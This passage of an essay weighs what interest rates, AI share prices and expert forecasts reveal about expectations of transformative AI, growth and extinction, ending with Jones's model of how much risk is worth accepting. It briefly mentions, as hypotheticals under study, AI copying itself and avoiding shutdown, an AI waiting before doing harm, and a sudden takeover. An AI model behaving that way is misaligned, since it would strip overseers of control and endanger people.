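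real rate = impatience + expected growth + yearly risk of death

One formula for the real interest rate adds together impatience, expected growth and the yearly risk of extinction. Impatience is the extra return people want just for waiting, and economists often put it at 1%. With 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. It would be 31% if everyone firmly expected 30% growth, and 4% if growth were 2% and the yearly risk of extinction were 1%. The formula assumes that a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

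Some evidence supports both parts of the argument. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth, though the data cover only a few decades, in which growth never came near 30%.

Hardly any investor is certain of a boom or of extinction, so the calculation needs probabilities. A bond that pays $1 after inflation in ten years is worth

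price = average of [(1 / 1.01)¹⁰ × consumption today / consumption in ten years]

The average covers all possible futures, and those in which everyone is dead count as zero. The table gives the ten-year real rate that follows from each price. In a boom, annual growth jumps from 2% to 30% after five years.

| What investors expect | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth, for certain | 3.0% |
| A 10% chance of a boom | 3.8% |
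| A 50% chance of a boom | 7.6% |
| A boom, for certain | 16.3% |
| 2% growth and a 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 4.1% |

A 50% chance of a boom raises interest rates only about a third as much as certainty does, because people still want savings in case the boom never comes.

### What current rates rule out

The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year real yield was about 2.95% in late September, a level that Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, says investors had not seen for 25 years. Both yields are high by recent standards but are consistent with an ordinary economy, since the median economist's forecast of 2.5% growth would give a real rate of 3.5% in the simple formula.

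Investors as a group are clearly not confident of explosive growth within ten years. But bond yields don't rule out a 10% chance of it, because that would add only 0.8 percentage points to the real interest rate, which is less than the simple model's error. Assuming no AI, the model predicted a 30-year real rate of 2.8% for the end of 2022, when the actual rate was 1.6%.

Chow and colleagues trust their estimates of how much AI should change the interest rate more than their estimates of its level. In their model, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 0.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, a 20% chance adds 1.1 points and a 45% chance adds about 3 points. A 50% chance within five years would add 13 points. Whether the AI is safe makes little difference to the rate. With the 45% chance, the rate is 5.8% if transformative AI would certainly bring a boom and 6.3% if it would certainly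 kill everyone.

Interest rates are therefore evidence about when investors expect AI to change everything, but not about whether they expect the change to be good. They also can't settle disputes about small risks. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply a risk of AI-caused catastrophe of about 0.09% a year until 2050. Even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, that risk would add less than 0.1 percentage points to interest rates.

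### Why real rates have risen

The 30-year real rate has risen by about 1.35 percentage points since the end of 2022. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise it by slightly less. Other causes of the rise are at least as plausible as a growing belief in AI among investors. Chow and colleagues attributed the earlier rise, during 2022, to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

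The neutral rate is the short-term real interest rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows down, and estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. To test several explanations for this rise, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the changes in the neutral rate over the three days around each of 26 AI model releases and 52 pieces of news about government budgets. Around the AI releases, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Budget news explained about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

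Their data end in September 2025, so they don't cover the further rise in 2026. Government debt may be part of the reason for that rise. They cite an earlier estimate that long-term real rates rise by about a quarter of a percentage point when the expected deficit grows by 1% of GDP. On that estimate, an expected deficit larger by 4% of GDP would raise rates about as much as a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. AI companies' borrowing also pushes rates up, as the Minneapolis Fed points out, and would do so even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

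In February 2026, the University of Chicago's Clark Center (2026) asked a panel of macroeconomists how the AI boom would affect the neutral rate over the next two years. Of the 44 who answered, nearly 60% expected a negligible effect of less than 0.2 points, as American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* reports. Because the poll covered only two years, an economist who expected AI to transform the economy in the 2030s could have given the same answer. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, had argued that AI would make room for rate cuts. Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) reports that two Fed officials thought the opposite.

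### How bond yields move around AI releases

If investors expect AI to bring explosive growth or extinction, impressive new models should raise long-term interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found that rates fell instead. Their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields on some long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

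To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number of dates in each year. They also allowed for having tested many bonds. Random dates produced a change as large as the real one about 4% of the time when the window was 15 trading days on either side of each date, and 13% of the time when it was 30 days. A second test that shifted the bond data in time gave 8% and 15%.

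The result is much stronger for models that seemed to bring advanced AI closer. Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier after 17 of the releases and later after 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases followed by earlier forecasts, and random dates matched that fall less than 1% of the time in the 15-day test. This makes coincidence less likely, but the releases came so close together that almost every trading day in the period was near one. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download. When both kinds of release are included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

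The fall is also hard to interpret. In the simple model, it means that each release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total is 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly risk. Investors would have had to lower their growth expectations by more than half of the normal level, or to have started out believing that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome was at least 2.9%. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

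One objection is that the gains from AI would go to shareholders rather than to people who live on wages. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Shareholders get richer, but people who live on wages and keep their savings in safe bonds expect to get poorer, so they save more and accept a lower return. Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that rich people have more influence on market prices and that 30% growth would have to benefit nearly everyone. The second claim is doubtful, since output can boom while wages collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

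Predicted interest rates depend heavily on the model. An earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), assumes that households compete for wealth because the richest will control the most AI labour. In that model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that good news about AI makes government debt safer, because faster growth would bring in more tax. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should fall around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change.

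The effect of AI on interest rates also depends on the type of growth it brings. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods would make saving less attractive, but a new treatment that added 20 healthy years would be a good reason to save. The bond evidence suggests that investors pay attention to AI, but it does not show what they expect from it.

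### Why investors might not bet on what they believe

A trader who expects AI to cause extinction can bet on higher interest rates, but the bet pays off only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the money. In a takeover as sudden as the one Yudkowsky describes, other investors would never become alarmed, so the bet would not pay off.

Chow and colleagues answer that such a trader could borrow and spend. Suppose the interest rate is zero and there is a 50% chance of extinction next year. Someone who borrows $10 would then repay $5 on average. This answer works for a government or a rich foundation, but most people can't borrow much without security, and they would have to repay the full $10 if they survived.

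Investors who correctly expect AI to raise real interest rates may also run out of money years before it does. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds loses about 20% of its value when real rates rise by one percentage point, and gains about 20% when they fall by the same amount. A trader who had bet three times their savings against such a fund would lose about 60% of those savings if rates fell by a point first.

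Anyone who made this bet when the essay appeared would by now have earned roughly a quarter of the amount they bet, before costs, because real rates have risen. But they would have earned the same if government debt had caused the whole rise, so the profit is little evidence that they were right about AI.

Chow and his co-authors estimated that a rise of three percentage points in long-term rates would earn about $1 trillion for people who had bet on it in the US government bond market alone. They doubt that professional investors would overlook so much money. This is a good reason to think investors have considered when AI researchers will succeed, but it doesn't mean they can predict it.

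### AI shares as insurance

Share prices are a worse guide to explosive growth than interest rates. A share's price depends on the gap between the required return and profit growth, so if AI raised both by the same amount, the price would not change. If AI raised growth from 5% to 7% and the required return from 8% to 11%, the price would fall from 33 to 25 times next year's profit. Share prices also can't measure the risk of extinction, because they reflect only futures in which someone is alive to receive the profits.

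AI shares might be expensive even if most investors expect to lose from AI. A programmer who fears for their job could buy shares in Nvidia, which would probably do well if AI replaced programmers. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this motive. AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve. Chen warns in a preface that one result, about when people would block AI development, is wrong as stated, but the results on share prices don't depend on it.

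In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. When it happens, total output rises by half but the typical investor's share falls by half, so that investor consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while dividends from other companies rise by only a fifth. The investor is cautious enough to value an extra dollar about three times as much after the leap as before it, and so pays a lot for shares that do well then. Founders and early investors own much of the AI industry privately, so listed AI shares are the only insurance available. The table gives share prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

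| Yearly chance of the leap | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a 20% chance that the leap kills everyone | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A risk of extinction makes AI shares less valuable, because insurance is useless to the dead.

The model probably overstates this effect. The richest tenth of American households own most shares, and many of them would gain from an AI boom, so they need less insurance than a programmer does. If people bought Nvidia shares as insurance, the price should rise when powerful AI seems closer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change around AI model releases. Stock market listings like Anthropic's should shrink the premium further, because they let ordinary investors buy shares that only insiders could own before.

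Even so, a high price alone is weak evidence of a bubble. Buyers might knowingly pay extra for AI shares as protection, as people do with fire insurance, and an analyst who valued the shares like any others might then conclude that they cost twice what they should. The shares would still be risky. If investors in Chen's model lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of a leap from 1% to 0.5%, AI shares would fall from 26.5 to 15.5 times dividends, a loss of about 41%, even without a bubble.

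Someone who buys AI shares as insurance against losing their job has no reason to borrow heavily to do so, or to plan on selling before prices fall. Insurance therefore can't explain the industry's debts or the deals in which chip makers finance their own customers, which makes these better evidence of a bubble than share prices.

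## How far to trust the forecasts, and how much weight a small risk deserves

Market prices show only roughly what investors expect from AI, so most of the evidence about its more extreme outcomes comes from people's forecasts. Enough of those forecasts have now passed their target dates to compare them with what happened.

### Forecasts of AI's abilities

Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with the results of the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and the heads of AI companies expected it slightly too early. Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the LEAP panel, also scores his own forecasts and finds several much too low.

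The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a check on this ranking, because its participants wrote down their probabilities before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
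| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were surprised too, but they had given these results two and a half times as much probability. Four results are a small sample, and all four depend on how fast language models improved. Still, forecasting contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 showed a similar pattern. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine learning researchers had improved.

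Todd's finding about company leaders has less evidence behind it. It rests on a rule of thumb that whatever they promised within six months took between six and 18 months. Delivery could therefore take three times as long as promised, so "slightly too early" understates the error. If the same ratio held over longer periods, AGI promised within two years would take two to six.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the equations that describe moving fluids, in September 2026.

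People who followed AI closely did much better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and a little too high on a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Todd, by contrast, predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by that September.

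Half of the 421 forecasters expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this to happen after 2030 forecast the test results just as accurately, so accuracy over one year is little help in judging whose long-range view is right.

Almost everyone underestimated revenue. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July, according to Todd. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined figure at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. This total is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through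 cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

Even *AI 2027* was too low on revenue. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. On most other measures, progress has been slower than in the scenario. Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own scenario in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and put the real pace at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted one. They calculate that at 75%, AI would take over coding at the leading company in mid-2027.

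The *AI 2027* team chose the measures itself, so the percentage is only a rough guide, but its list of failed predictions is informative. China merges its AI projects into one in the story but has not done so in reality. Leading American companies are less secure than the story's OpenBrain, and the survey that the team uses to track public concern about AI shows no increase. The 421 forecasters also expected more public concern than there was. *AI 2027* has so far been much better at predicting the technology than people's reactions to it, and its two endings depend on those reactions.

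### Forecasts of the economy

Those who expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now have so far been about right. GDP growth is within its normal range. The evidence of job losses is mostly limited to young workers and office jobs, and AI's role in those losses is still disputed.

This success doesn't support the sceptics over their opponents, because both made the same forecast. Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. In *AI 2027*, GDP starts to grow rapidly only towards the end of 2027.

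AI revenue has also been too small to show up in world output. The rise from $30 billion to $105 billion added about 0.06% to the roughly $120 trillion world economy. If revenue tripled twice more, it would be about $950 billion, or 0.8% of world output, which economists would start to notice. You and Bye calculate that revenue tripling every year would match today's entire world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive, but it shows that either revenue growth slows sharply or the economy changes enormously by the early 2030s. Growth may already be slowing, since the two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

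The record on AI's abilities is a good reason to think rapid progress is more likely than the 13% to 14% that superforecasters and economists gave it in Karger's survey. It is not evidence about how such AI would affect growth or whether it would be dangerous. The economic record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's effects lag behind its abilities, but only for the first few years. Someone who accepts both points can expect AI to become very capable and the economy to change late.

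Neither record shows whose catastrophe forecast to believe. Across all 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide, so they don't underestimate every new technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between each person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

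### An attempt to settle the disagreement

Long discussion hasn't resolved the disagreement about catastrophe either. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an experiment from April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were specialists recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued with each other online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

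The sceptics and the worried group estimated the chance that by 2100 AI causes human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

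Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator will find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Although a positive finding would alarm the sceptics and a negative one would reassure the worried group, on average the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

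An example shows why the effect is so small. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some warning sign by 2030. The estimate would rise to 3.4% if the sign appeared and fall to 0.4% if it didn't, which averages to today's 1% (0.2 × 3.4% + 0.8 × 0.4%). Whether the sign appears is an informative question by the experiment's standards, but either answer leaves the sceptic far below 20%.

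Neither group's forecast about extinction depended strongly on progress in most AI abilities or on near-term economic effects. A sceptic from 2023 could therefore have been badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and still see no reason to change that forecast.

The groups' long-range expectations explained more of their disagreement. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (the sceptics put the probability at 90%, the worried group at 88%). But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups nearly agreed when the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as widespread misery or the loss of half the population, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics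 at 30%. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

Both groups would also have learned a lot from finding out whether their own peers had changed their minds. If each side mainly trusts its own circle, more debate between the sides may achieve little. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose these 22 people for their disagreement, so the results don't show how divided experts are in general.

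### Past technologies or the mechanism

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first.

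Past technologies are a good guide to how AI will be adopted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, since a new service has to spread from city to city and satisfy one regulator after another. The economic record so far is consistent with slow adoption.

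The same method failed badly in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years after the list appeared in 2000, which suggests a chance of about 4% a year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. AI solved one within a few months. The past rate was based on human mathematicians, so it could not show how quickly AI would solve the problems.

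A takeover would also be unprecedented, so its absence from history is weak evidence that it won't happen. But reasoning about how a takeover would happen is also unreliable, because any step can be wrong and events rarely correct the mistake in time. The successful forecasts about technology in *AI 2027* support its account of how AI research speeds up, but not yet its account of what goals AI systems would have.

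### Harford's objection to catastrophe probabilities

The economist and columnist Tim Harford doubts that catastrophe forecasts are the same kind of thing as ordinary ones. Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, made vague predictions testable by setting an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction this way. Harford suspects that many such forecasts serve other purposes, such as starting a conversation, winning attention or building a reputation, and that they distract people from nuclear war and pandemics.

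He adds that even an accurate number can be useless. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power. But they didn't ask whether mainframes or laptops and games consoles would supply it, which was what their company needed to know. A perfect forecast of deaths from AI could similarly miss a future in which everyone survives but nobody has any influence.

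Harford sees more value in forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can observe these and may learn something from them about larger ones. Suppose that AI caused one disaster a year with at least 1,000 deaths, and that disasters ten times as deadly were always ten times as rare. A disaster that killed 800 million people would then happen about once in 800,000 years. This method may work for accidents and perhaps for misuse. It would not work for an AI system that waited before doing harm, because there would be no small disasters to count.

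The objection is very persuasive against numbers with no date or definition. It is less persuasive against LEAP's questions, which have both, though nobody can score those answers yet either. A government deciding whether to restrict AI acts on some view of the risk even if it never writes down a number. An explicit estimate at least lets other people see whether the decision depends on it.

### How reliable AI forecasters are

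AI models can make thousands of forecasts cheaply, and on short-range questions they are now about as good as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. But the Institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

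Hardly any long-range forecasts can be scored yet. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), two AI systems put the chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. This agreement is encouraging, but all three could have relied on the same published evidence and made the same mistake.

About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still behind top superforecasters, but the Institute had not yet finished a proper test.

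Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show a government what effect a policy would have. LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. Slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths, because rapid progress might be more likely in a world where rival countries are racing and ignoring safety, and a slowdown might leave that rivalry in place. The Institute is studying the difference between a condition and a cause with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

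AIRO's catastrophe forecasts are among the hardest to make because they are long-range, depend on future AI progress and are sometimes conditional. Success on ForecastBench is therefore little reason to prefer AIRO's 6% estimate for 2050 to the 2% from LEAP's experts.

### How a small risk can outweigh a large gain

Uncertainty about these numbers matters because even a small risk can be too serious to ignore. A 2% chance of at least 800 million deaths means at least 16 million expected deaths, more than tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would cause in six years at the 2023 rate. AI might also save many lives and make people much richer, so decisions about it have to weigh those benefits against the risk.

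In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. He starts from the value Americans place on their own lives, about $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

Suppose each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. The expected loss is then 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12% from the start, and they should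 never use the AI.

How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
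|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

People would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich if γ is 1. If γ is 2 or 3, they soon have most of the benefit that money can bring and a great deal to lose from extinction.

Jones made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration. In a richer version of the model, he instead works out the largest one-off risk worth accepting. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. A year is therefore worth 6 today, and even infinite wealth could raise that only to 7. Jones assumes 2% growth without AI, a death rate of 1% a year and a discount rate of 1%. The value of the whole future is then:

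- without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325
- with AI and 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 342
- with AI, 10% growth and half the death rate: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458

Using AI is worthwhile if the chance of survival times the value with AI exceeds 325. That allows a risk of up to 4.9% for growth alone (1 − 325/342), and up to 29% if AI also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

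| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 3, a 3% risk of extinction isn't worth taking, even for unlimited wealth. Longer life changes the answer so much because it is the same kind of good that extinction would take away, and it doesn't lose value as people get richer.

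Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens life. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen life. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. Many people will find the 91% figure hard to accept. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he acknowledges that many would consider extinction worse.

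The sceptics' final estimate in the 2023 experiment, 0.12%, is below every limit in the table. The worried group's 20% is far too high to accept in exchange for growth alone if γ is 2 or 3, but it is acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. Some sceptics still wanted strong precautions. One argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity is 1% or 25%, since both are "too damn high".

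These limits come from comparing using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that waiting may be better if safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. His case with γ at 2, 10% growth and a halved death rate gives an example. If the risk today is 20%, using AI at once is worth 0.8 × 458 = 366, compared with 325 for never using it. Waiting ten years and then facing a 10% risk is worth about 394. On these assumptions, a ten-year wait is better than using AI at once if it lowers the risk from 20% to below about 17%.
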